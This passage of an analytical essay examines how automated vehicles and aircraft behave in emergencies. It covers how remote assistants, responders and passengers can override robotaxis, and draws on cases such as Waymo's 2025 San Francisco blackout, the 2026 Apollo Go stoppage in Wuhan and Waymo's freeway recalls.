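| Known hazard left in place | Chernobyl | Someone with the authority to stop operation until engineers have fixed the problem |

Some cases belong in more than one row. Chernobyl also involved an action that was wrong for the situation, and the 737 MAX belongs in three rows. In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The FAA had reminded pilots how to use the cut-out switches. It and Boeing let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which meant relying on pilots again.

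Better prediction wouldn't have helped at Chernobyl, where a known hazard was left in place. Wrong assumptions about people are fairly easy to find, because a company can time twenty ordinary pilots in a simulator. Wrong triggers and wrong actions are harder to find, because developers have to think of a condition before they can test it. But MCAS would have failed the simplest test of this kind, which is to see what happens when its only sensor breaks. I think the Qantas case is the only one that a careful team might well have missed.

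### Why better development may still miss some emergencies

People who favour controlling the risk during development can cite all four cases. In each one, engineers later changed the design, which protected every user at once. Cruise could send the same correction to hundreds of cars, whereas a driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Regulators can also make developers look for such problems earlier. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require manufacturers to describe how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition. During testing, manufacturers must also report hard braking on faster roads and the objects that appeared to cause it, which could reveal wrong triggers before the public uses the cars.

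However, three of the four corrections came after the design had hurt or killed people, and Chernobyl's came after a warning and a disaster. Developers can remove the combination of conditions that caused an accident, but other dangerous combinations remain. If only 20 conditions mattered to a robotaxi after a crash, each either present or absent, such as rain, a hidden pedestrian or a map error, they could combine in over a million ways. Testing every pair of conditions is manageable, since there are only 760 possible settings of two conditions and one test run covers 190 of them. But there are 77,520 possible settings of four conditions, and the dragging in San Francisco probably required about four: a woman had to land in the lane, the lidars had to miss most of her, her leg had to point sideways, and the map had to be wrong.

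Longer road or flight tests don't solve this either. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 28 million hours, a manufacturer would need about 84 million hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take 96 years to log that many.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add that cars with the same software can all fail at the same time. A bad update or a large power cut can put hundreds of them into a situation that their developers did not foresee, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025. Human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. Although shared software has the great advantage that one correction reaches every car, it also spreads any oversight to all of them.

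Both sides are partly right, and they have less to disagree about if developers stop trying to list every cause of an emergency. A car that can no longer detect what it hit can stay where it is, whether the reason is a hidden pedestrian, a dirty lidar or something nobody thought of. The redesigned MCAS limits how far it can push the nose down, whatever the sensors report. These precautions have drawbacks. MCAS is now unavailable whenever its sensors disagree, and a fleet of cars that stop whenever their software is uncertain can block a city's streets. But developers can estimate these drawbacks much more easily than they can predict the next unusual accident.

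For the combinations developers still miss, a human override helps only if the error lasts long enough for someone to act. Nobody could have cancelled the first pitch-down on Qantas 72 in time, but MCAS repeated its error for minutes, and an override saved the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. Developers have some control over whether people get enough time. Cruise's car stood still for a twentieth of a second before it moved again. If its developers had made it wait for 30 seconds, the remote assistants would have had about 25 seconds to look at the video and tell the car to stay where it was.

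## What happens after the vehicle has stopped

Once a vehicle has stopped, people usually have minutes rather than seconds to deal with it. A remote assistant can look through the cameras, speak to the passenger or send somebody out. But a stopped vehicle also creates dangers, some of which grow the longer it stands there. A driver who doesn't notice a car stopped in a live lane may hit it, and a car in the middle of a junction can hold up a fire engine. A passenger may have to choose between sitting in the car and walking across traffic. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require robotaxi companies to have licences and emergency response plans because their vehicles have blocked first responders.

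Waiting would have been right for Cruise's car in 2023 because a woman was underneath it. Waiting is harder to justify when hundreds of undamaged cars do it at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, such as a blackout, the car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees the state's robotaxi passenger services.

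| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | The first signals go dark, and the cars pass them without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and hurries to park or recall the cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in the areas still without power |

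Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They recorded 1,593 stops of 120 seconds or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, which works out to fewer than 64 stops, people had to retrieve the car, though some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved.

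Waymo warns against using the 1,593 stops to measure how much its cars obstructed the city. The commission counts a stop when a car can't proceed for at least two minutes without outside help, whatever the reason. Some of the cars were stuck in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, or had met an erratic driver. Waymo adds that it can't be sure a car needed help unless an expert reviews that stop.

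These are fair points, but the count could also make the evening look better than it was. It leaves out stops of less than two minutes, and a car that waited for two minutes counts the same as one that waited for an hour. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's answer gave no durations. The 96% figure is good evidence that the cars could still drive, but it doesn't show how long they blocked a junction before moving.

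Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but they may help less in an emergency that causes hundreds of cars to send requests about something else, such as flooded streets.

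### Why a cautious rule can fail across a fleet

Having a single car check with a person before it crosses a dark junction is sensible. But if cars send requests faster than the assistants can answer them, the wait can grow quickly, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose each of $N$ cars drives for $Z$ minutes between requests and then waits $W$ minutes for an answer. Each car makes one request every $Z + W$ minutes, so together they make $N/(Z+W)$ requests a minute. If the assistants are working flat out and answer $\mu$ requests a minute, the two rates must be equal:

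$$\frac{N}{Z+W} = \mu \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = \frac{N}{\mu} - Z$$

The average wait is the number of vehicles divided by the requests answered per minute, minus the minutes between each vehicle's requests. With 829 vehicles, 40 answers a minute and 10 minutes between requests, the wait is 20.7 − 10, or about 10.7 minutes. The 829 comes from Waymo, but the other two inputs are illustrative. Even with those inputs, the result is probably too high because the 829 vehicles weren't all in the area at the same time.

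With these numbers, each car spends slightly more than half its time standing still, and about 429 cars are waiting at any moment. With fewer than 400 cars, the assistants could keep up and hardly any car would wait long. Above 400, every 40 extra cars add a minute to each car's wait. A threshold like this would fit Waymo's account, in which the fleet had little trouble for five hours and then fell behind, although Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to check.

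| Change to the example | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7 minutes |
| Assistants answer 80 requests a minute | 0.4 minutes |
| Each car asks every 20 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| Only 415 cars are on the road | 0.4 minutes |

The company would find it hard to double the number of assistants within minutes on a Saturday evening. It can reduce the number of requests by marking the blackout on the cars' maps, or reduce the number of cars by suspending the service, although the cars must first find somewhere to park. It could also let a car proceed if nobody has answered within, say, 30 seconds. That would clear the junctions, but it would remove the human check in the conditions for which the developers wanted it.

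### How many vehicles each assistant supports

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026) replied that its driverless trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no remote assistant responds. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Tesla didn't say how many vehicles each assistant supports.

According to Waymo's letter, about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That works out to about 43 vehicles per assistant. The companies also differ in what they let assistants do with a stuck vehicle.

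| Company | Vehicles per assistant on duty | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 43 | Answer questions and suggest a path; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Not given | Nudge the car a short distance; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Motional | Not given | Approve or suggest a path; the company may send field staff |
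| May Mobility | Not given | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre |
| Nuro | Not given | Give limited, structured input |
| Aurora | Not given | Give information and advice |

Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph function outside training, so we don't know how well it works on a real motorway.

Waymo's assistants take requests from a shared pool and don't watch cars continuously, so a ratio of 43 cars to one assistant doesn't mean that each person monitors 43 cars. The company says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds". In most cases, the car resolves its question before anybody answers. Waymo wrote this less than three weeks after its filing on the power cut. Both accounts can be true, because slow responses on one evening may barely change an average over millions of ordinary miles.

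The calculation leaves out how often the cars request help. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Suppose, again for illustration, that each request takes an assistant 30 seconds to answer. Waymo's 70 assistants could then answer 140 requests a minute, and requests from 3,000 cars would start to queue only if each car sent one more often than about every 21 minutes. That capacity may be enough on a normal day, but Waymo sends each request only to people certified to handle it, so fewer than 70 may be available for an unusual problem.

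Several companies told Markey's staff that their vehicles are often designed to stop, typically at the roadside, if they can't reach a remote assistant in time. This is a reasonable fallback for one vehicle in a dead spot. But if the network fails across a whole city, the same rule could stop every vehicle that needs help, and having more remote assistants would make no difference.

### The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

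Something like this may have happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that calls to the traffic police began at about 8:57 pm. Robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go had stopped on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. The police said more than 100 had stopped and blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it, according to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

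A column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more specific cause. It says the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were, but it doesn't cite an official finding. One passenger's account, repeated in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), slightly supports this, since customer service told him there was a network fault. As of early September, the company still hadn't published the cause. If the column is right, the cars stopped as their developers had programmed them to, which left some of them in the middle lane of a ring road.

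That passenger got out fairly easily. His car stopped after a turn, and the screen showed instructions to stay inside with his seat belt on because staff would arrive in about 5 minutes. After 10 minutes he pressed the SOS button. An employee answered, said help was on its way and let him get out. The door opened normally.

Other passengers could open their doors too, but were afraid to step out with traffic passing on both sides. Some called the police. According to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, local media reported that some people were inside for nearly two hours. The police said everyone got out safely and nobody was hurt. 凤凰网 adds that several drivers couldn't avoid the stopped cars and hit them from behind.

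A door that opens is therefore a poor remedy on a ring road. Whether the passenger should use it depends on how long help will take. Let $r$ be the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the stopped car, $T$ the minutes until help arrives and $m$ the risk of walking to safety. As long as the risks are small and the injuries would be about equally bad, leaving is safer if

$$m < rT$$

Suppose the chance of a collision is 0.1% for each minute a passenger stays in the vehicle, and walking across the lanes carries a 1% risk. If staff arrive in 5 minutes, staying carries a 0.5% risk and is the better choice. If they take two hours, staying carries a risk of about 11%, and the passenger should have left at the start. These numbers are invented, but they show why an on-screen promise of help in 5 minutes can do harm if nobody comes. Waymo tells passengers to stay seated with their belts on,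 but allows them to leave if they think it best. Passengers can't judge that well unless the company gives them an honest estimate of the wait.

In July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China was authorising robotaxis again after a suspension of several months. Apollo Go's cars returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August, according to FintecDaily. Meanwhile, officials had finished drafting a mandatory national standard that would require a car to choose a reasonable response with its own systems if it loses its connection or remote help. The standard's effect will depend largely on whether stopping in the middle lane still counts as a reasonable response.

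### Deciding whether to move a stopped car

Getting a car out of the stopped state can be harder than getting it in. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine this step for privately owned automated cars, because most earlier research ends when the car reaches its minimal risk condition. They begin with nearly 30 reasons why a car might have stopped, in three groups:

- **Driving failures within the operational design domain:** a crash, a hardware or software fault, a lost radio link, or a change in conditions such as sudden ice or an object on the road.
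- **Reaching the limits of that domain:** for instance, the car leaves it and the driver doesn't take over, or the sensors no longer provide reliable information.
- **Events the design didn't cover:** passengers behaving badly, hazards the developers could have foreseen but left out, and combinations that nobody imagined.

The reason for the stop affects what the car can safely do next. A car that stopped for heavy rain can drive on when the rain ends. A car that has lost part of its power supply may be able to crawl to the hard shoulder, or it may fail again on the way.

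A remote operator has to work this out. Kröger and Brettin describe a job with roughly these steps:

1. Realise what the task is, and understand what is happening in and around the car, if necessary by talking to the people inside.
2. Find out whether the cause of the stop has gone, or whether the car could go a short way in a degraded state.
3. Plan how the car will rejoin traffic, and check the manoeuvre that the car proposes or find another one.
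4. If necessary, switch off the automated driving system, take control and watch how the car behaves.
5. Hand control back once the problem is over.

After hours with little to do, the operator may have to do all this quickly, possibly for several cars. Most of the information comes from the stopped car, which may itself have failed. Some operators also can't see the passengers. Motional's remote staff, for example, have no access to cameras or microphones inside the cabin. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes rather likely at first, and see much the same irony here as Bainbridge saw in control rooms.

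The best choice also depends on where the car is. In a motorway lane, the operator has a strong reason to move it, but the link could drop halfway, the damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers could be surprised when a stationary car starts to move. On the hard shoulder, it is often better to leave the car alone, even if it seems to be working again, because rejoining fast traffic from a standstill is risky. Mistakes are less dangerous on city streets because speeds are lower. The comparison between $m$ and $rT$ applies here too, with $m$ as the risk of moving the car.

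### What the rules leave out

Under the EU rules that Kröger and Brettin discuss, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The rules include no procedure for cases where the cause remains. Read literally, they would keep a car with a broken sensor in a motorway lane when it might be safest to crawl 30 metres to the shoulder. They also have no specific provisions for partial failures, such as the loss of a backup power supply, and leave the operating instructions to the manufacturer.

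National rules add detail but differ. In Germany, the operator checks the manoeuvres that the car proposes and must suggest another if the car asks for one. In Switzerland, if the car can't leave the stopped state by itself, only a driver who has come to the scene may move it. The Swiss rule avoids the risk of a dropped link but makes $T$ longer. ISO 23793-1, the standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires some human interaction before the car resumes its trip, which appears stricter than the EU wording.

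Sometimes the operator may have to choose between staying and moving when both are unacceptably dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest that developers could prevent this by keeping a car out of places where its emergency stop would end in an unacceptable position, even if it can otherwise drive there well. A long tunnel without a hard shoulder might then be off limits. Alternatively, developers could let a damaged car continue slowly to a better stopping place, though it would then drive for longer with a fault.

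Their evidence shows that the decision is complicated, but not how often operators would get it wrong. They traced only five of the causes through diagrams of yes-or-no questions, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and the risk levels in their examples are illustrative. They also warn that fleets bring further problems, since a hard shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles. What happened in San Francisco and Wuhan suggests that leaving out fleets is a serious omission for robotaxis.

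### Limiting where people can drive remotely

If an operator takes control to move a stopped car and the connection fails halfway, the car may stop again in a worse place, as in the earlier construction-site example.

Brettin and colleagues propose that a person should drive a vehicle remotely only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself if the link fails. They want a dedicated on-board system for this. At present, companies choose where to allow remote driving mainly by network quality. A second connection helps, but carmakers don't control the phone masts or how many other people are using them. Under the proposal, the operator at the construction site would be allowed to start only if the car could stop safely at every point on the way through.

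Braking in a straight line probably isn't good enough. In an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers tested this on an urban road with another vehicle close behind and concluded that it could be unsafe. The dedicated system would therefore have to perceive its surroundings and choose where to stop. Finding a safe place to stop within the next few metres is a much smaller task than following temporary markings past workers and machinery, so developers might build a system that can stop safely in a construction site well before they build one that can drive through it.

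The proposal conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system rather than of a separate system. It would also rule out remote driving in some of the places where it would be most useful for moving a stranded car. Brettin and colleagues have illustrated the proposal with an example but have not yet tested it on the road.

Tesla's speed limit reduces the same danger more simply. At 10 mph, a car braking at 5 m/s² stops in about 2 metres, plus whatever distance it covers before it detects that the link has failed. The short stopping distance makes a collision less likely, but the car can still lose its connection on a railway crossing and stop there.

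## Which forms of override work, and who should hold them

Some truck drivers switch off their automatic braking near motorway slip roads, because a car that joins close in front can make the truck brake unnecessarily. They occasionally forget to switch it on again, so an override they had good reason to use for half a minute lasts for the rest of the journey.

### Pausing a system instead of stopping it

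In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses the truck example to argue for an option between shutting a system down and letting it run. He uses "intervention" only for temporary changes and calls permanent ones reconfigurations. A system has *intervenability* if it gives people everything they need to make such temporary changes.

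An emergency stop ends the process, which someone then has to restart. Restarting can be slow and expensive, so people tend to avoid using the stop. After an intervention, the system instead keeps running in the background and takes over again when a preset time is up or the person ends the pause. In the truck, a button would briefly suspend automatic braking, and the system would then switch it back on and alert the driver.

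Suppose a driver passes 20 slip roads in four hours. If the driver pauses automatic braking for 30 seconds at each one, the truck goes without it for 10 minutes in total. If the driver instead switches it off at the first slip road and forgets to turn it back on, the truck goes without it for most of the four hours.

A pause can also end at a bad moment. If the time runs out while a car is still close in front, the truck may brake just when the driver has stopped expecting it. Herrmann therefore wants everyone affected to be able to tell when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control during it. He would also let a system end an intervention that might become dangerous. This reopens the dispute about who has the last word, because the system might end the pause due to the same false detection the driver wanted to suppress.

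Herrmann thinks it's time to consider reconfiguring the system if drivers press the button at every slip road. That requires the truck to record each intervention, preferably with the driver's reason. The records would also help fill the gap in the data on how often drivers cancel automatic braking and whether they were right.

### Which interventions fit into the time available

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by mental effort, which depends mostly on how much planning each one requires. The last column uses the time budget to apply his levels to emergency responses.

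| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | When it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system, which later resumes | Interrupting automatic parking until some children have passed | Before or after the response, or during a slow one |
| 2 | Takes detailed control for a while, or gives short commands | Driving through a construction site | Before or after the response, or during a slow one |
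| 3 | Temporarily changes data, a threshold or a rule | Reducing speed through a scenic landscape | Before or after |
| 4 | Makes such a change to see what happens | Raising the threshold of a heating alarm | Before, in a simulator or on a test track |
| 5 | Makes a change for a future period | Reducing garden watering for some days | Before |
| 6 | Changes several processes that affect one another | Delaying several appliances until the sun is out | Before, or after a whole fleet has stopped |

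A driver may take over by habit, with little conscious thought, and still need two or three seconds to make the first movement, so less planning doesn't always mean a faster response. The levels are therefore a better guide to what people can do before and after an emergency than during one.

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and carry out actions, and hasn't tested them. He says single functions of this kind exist, such as a "party" button on a heating system, but there is no complete interface designed for intervention. He also expects laboratory tests to be difficult because the problems that call for intervention are rare and hard to reproduce.

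### Limits on where and how fast a car may drive

Regulators can intervene long before an emergency by limiting where a car may go, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does through permits. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), Waymo's permit for Northern California covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose until November 2025, when the DMV extended it to the whole Bay Area and Sacramento. A permit that excludes a dangerous tunnel works even if nobody is watching when a car fails.

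A speed limit can also make a later override more useful. In the earlier 20-metre example, a person in a car travelling at 50 km/h had 0.57 seconds to start braking. At 30 km/h, the same car needs only 4.3 metres to stop, so it can travel 15.7 metres before braking, which takes about 1.9 seconds. A person who needs 1.5 seconds to react would stop in time at the lower speed.

But slow cars can obstruct other traffic, and a robotaxi limited to 30 km/h can't safely use a motorway. Companies and regulators can still use low limits where people are likely to step into the road, such as outside a school at the end of the day.

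### Should users choose whom the car protects?

Users could also have a say before an emergency. *The Ethical Knob* (Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, 2017) proposes that passengers set how their car weighs their own safety against that of others when it can't protect both. The knob runs from altruist, which favours other people, through impartial to egoist, which favours the passengers. Users would then make this choice instead of the manufacturer, and could be responsible for the decision their car carries out.

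A simplified version shows what the knob does. Let $w$ be the weight the user gives to passengers, from 0 (altruist) to 1 (egoist). Suppose that a car which stays in its lane has a 60% chance of killing a pedestrian, and one which swerves has a 30% chance of killing its only passenger. The car swerves if

$$0.3\,w < 0.6\,(1-w)$$

This holds whenever $w$ is below two-thirds, so the car swerves at the impartial setting of 0.5. The passenger would have to turn the knob well towards egoist to change that.

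Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) argue in *Autonomous Cars* that letting people choose their own cars' settings would leave everyone worse off, and that the law should impose one setting that minimises harm. They describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all choose selfishly.

Suppose a town has 100 emergencies a year in which a car must kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. Each year, 100 people die if every car minimises deaths, and 200 die if every car protects its passenger. A resident who switches to the selfish setting removes the risk inside their own car but barely changes their risk from other cars when walking. Everyone therefore has a reason to switch, but if they all do, and people walk and ride equally often, everyone's risk doubles. Making the death-minimising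 setting mandatory prevents this because residents can rely on their neighbours not to switch.

Gogoll and Müller's appeal to self-interest is weaker for someone who travels only by car, since that person would be safest if all cars put their passengers first. That person still has a moral reason to accept the mandatory setting, because pedestrians haven't agreed to die for someone else's journey. Germany's ethics commission similarly wrote that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

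The case for a single setting is stronger than the case for the knob, but either would probably affect few crashes. Both require the car to estimate how many people it endangers and how likely each is to die, and Cruise's robotaxi didn't detect that a woman was underneath it. In most emergencies, braking early protects everybody. A town would probably protect pedestrians better by limiting speeds than by regulating the knob.

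### Advice and remote driving after a stop

After a stop, Waymo's assistants mostly send the car suggestions, which it can reject, while Tesla's staff can drive its cars at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

Advice tolerates a slow connection better than remote driving does, and the car can still stop for a child the assistant couldn't see. But advice doesn't help if the car rejects every path because it misclassifies a plastic sheet as a wall, or if the software that would follow the advice has failed. In either case, a remote driver may still be able to move the car.

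Suppose a car has stopped in a live lane 30 metres from a safe place. A remote driver could move it there at 10 mph in about 7 seconds. Waymo's rarely needed function for moving a car off a fast road at 2 mph would take 34 seconds, during which another vehicle might hit it. But if the connection delays commands by one second, a car at 10 mph travels another 4.5 metres before it receives the command to brake, compared with 0.9 metres at 2 mph. The higher speed is therefore attractive on an empty stretch of motorway but dangerous next to a crowd.

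Remote staff should probably give advice by default and drive the car slowly only when advice has failed, with the car's own collision braking still on if it works. The evidence doesn't show which company's method leads to fewer injuries, since neither has published how often its staff step in.

Advice can be dangerous too, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed. An answer that releases a stopped car works much like an override, so companies should be as careful about who may give it as about who may drive.

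### What police and firefighters can order a car to do

A firefighter may urgently need to move a robotaxi, but has no account with the company and no time to look for a manual. California addressed this in a 2024 law, AB 1777, whose requirements took effect in July 2026. Companies with driverless cars must:

- keep a dedicated telephone line open for emergency services;
- fit each car with a two-way voice link, so that a responder beside it can talk to a remote operator;
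- direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an *emergency geofencing* message, an electronic notice that marks the area on a map.

Police can also send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV adopted more detailed rules on 28 April 2026. In its proposal, the DMV wanted companies to answer responders' calls within 30 seconds and give responders access to a manual override for moving a car. The final rules also let the DMV restrict part of a company's operations to protect public safety, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide After California Calls Them An ‘Imminent Hazard’* (2026).

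These tools work at very different speeds. A geofencing message can keep cars away from a fire that will burn for an hour, but after two minutes a car travelling at 30 mph may already have covered a mile. The voice link is more useful for a car that is blocking a fire engine. If nobody answers, the manual override is better, although the responder needs to know how to use it.

Texas relies more on licensing and preparation. The 2025 law behind the rules that EMS1 reported requires a company's emergency plan to explain how responders can reach a support specialist, tell whether the car is driving itself and remove it from the road. The state can suspend the authorisation of a company whose cars endanger the public. A plan helps only if the responder at the scene has read it, so California's voice link is probably better for an officer who has never dealt with a robotaxi.

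### Waymo's freeway trouble as a test

Incidents in 2026 tested whether people outside a robotaxi could control it with cones, signs, hand signals and patrol cars. Most weren't emergencies, and none involved an official command sent to the car's software. But when a car ignores a cone or an officer, people outside it still lose their most immediate ways to intervene.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
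| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed freeway lanes; Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 vehicles, updates their software and begins to return to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco |
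| 6 November | A car tries to get past police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides in every market |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, or both. The second cause is a fault in the decision rule. Swerving away from a merging lorry may be sound in ordinary traffic, but not if there are workers in the gap the car moves into. Waymo's June update changed these priorities, made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and gave remote assistants more ways to help.

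The update didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Eleven is a small number for a company that provides over half a million trips a week, though only some of those trips use freeways. But the DMV had reason to act before somebody was hurt. It called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

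The incident on Interstate 280 involved a rolling road block. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, explains that one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to keep other drivers behind them. This creates a gap in the traffic where crews can, for example, clear debris. Drivers who have never seen a rolling road block usually understand what to do.

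The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block its path, and that the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

The officers' override worked because they put something solid in front of the car's sensors. Herrmann mentions a gentler version, in which a driver stands between a tree and a self-parking car to make it turn earlier. Controlling a car this way requires no password or telephone call, but it is dangerous on a freeway. A telephone line would have been too slow to replace it, because a car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres in the 30 seconds that the DMV proposed to allow a company just to answer.

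One of the November recalls concerned closed lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that California will reconsider its ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

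The other recall concerned junctions where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from the minor car site AutoSpies, gives the fullest account. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the software almost six months later, on 6 November.

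The officer's override began clearly, but the car ended it when it could no longer detect the officer. A better rule would keep the instruction in force until the officer cancels it. Officers sometimes walk away without cancelling it, so the car could contact a remote assistant after a minute or two. It should also report that an officer had stopped it, because an assistant who sees only live video of an empty junction might make the same mistake as the software.

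### What a passenger could do

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a ride Elliot Slade took home to San Francisco with his fiancée in May. He said that their car sped up through a construction zone while police chased it, and that he thought they would die. The car eventually left the highway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

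Slade could see something that the software had apparently missed, which is the best reason to intervene. But passengers in these cars have no working pedals. They can ask the car to pull over or call the company's support staff. Explaining the problem to staff takes time, and a car that pulls over in a construction zone may stop among the workers.

A more useful button for a passenger in Slade's position would slow the car and connect the passenger to someone who can see through its cameras. At a gentle 2 m/s², the car would slow from 65 mph to 25 mph in about 9 seconds, probably before anyone answered. The passenger wouldn't have to choose a stopping place, and a false alarm would usually delay the trip by only a few minutes. Slowing to 25 mph in fast traffic is dangerous, though, so the car would have to account for the vehicles behind it and might have to slow less.

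### Keeping overrides away from the wrong people

Anyone can abuse an override that is open to everyone. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A uniform or a reflective vest is weak proof of authority, but a car that requires better proof may ignore a bystander trying to keep it away from an injured cyclist.

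In a city, an autonomous car can reasonably obey a signal to stop from almost anyone, but it should be more careful about a signal to go. A false signal to stop usually blocks a lane for a while, whereas a false signal to go could send the car into a crowd, so the car should follow a signal to go only if its own sensors show that the way is clear. On a motorway, a false stop can kill, so the car needs better evidence before it obeys a signal to stop.

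Checking who sent a command (*authentication*) also takes up some of the available time. A company can check the sender of a geofencing message if the check takes less than the two minutes. A passenger's button has to work at once, and being in the car is reasonable proof that the passenger has something at stake.

| Command | Who should have it | What abuse could do | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
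| Slow down and call for help | Passengers | Delay one car | None beforehand; a record afterwards |
| Stop, or stay where you are | Police, road workers and, at low speed, bystanders | Block a lane | The car's own view of the person and the traffic |
| Move a stopped car | Responders at the scene and remote staff | Injure someone beside the car | Identification, a low speed limit and collision braking |
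| Keep out of an area | Emergency services | Cut a district off from the service | A verified sender and an automatic expiry time |
| Stop or recall the fleet | A few people at the company | Block a whole city | Approval by two people, one area at a time |

Fleet-wide commands need the strictest checks because one stolen password or mistake can affect every car. If a false command stopped 3,000 cars that couldn't restart themselves, 20 crews each clearing three cars an hour would need 50 hours to move them all. A company should normally tell its cars to finish their trips or leave the area, so that they don't block junctions as happened in the San Francisco power cut. It should order an immediate stop only when driving on is more dangerous. No remote command should be able to switch off collision braking across a fleet.

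An override can also be too well protected. After an earthquake, the mobile network may be down, so the remote operator can't help and the geofencing message doesn't arrive. A firefighter from another county may not have the right login. Responders need a way to move a car without a network connection or a login, such as a control behind a panel that they can open with a standard tool. Someone could misuse the tool, but only on one car at a time and in view of anyone passing.

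Records of use make it easier to keep some overrides available. In Herrmann's example, when a homeowner cancels a burglar alarm, the security service must be able to verify that the resident did it. A robotaxi could similarly record who gave each command, what its cameras showed and when the command ended. Such a record won't stop a determined attacker, but it may deter a passenger from misusing an override out of boredom, and it protects an officer who stopped a car for a good reason that the software missed.

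## Trading systems and AI agents that act faster than their operators

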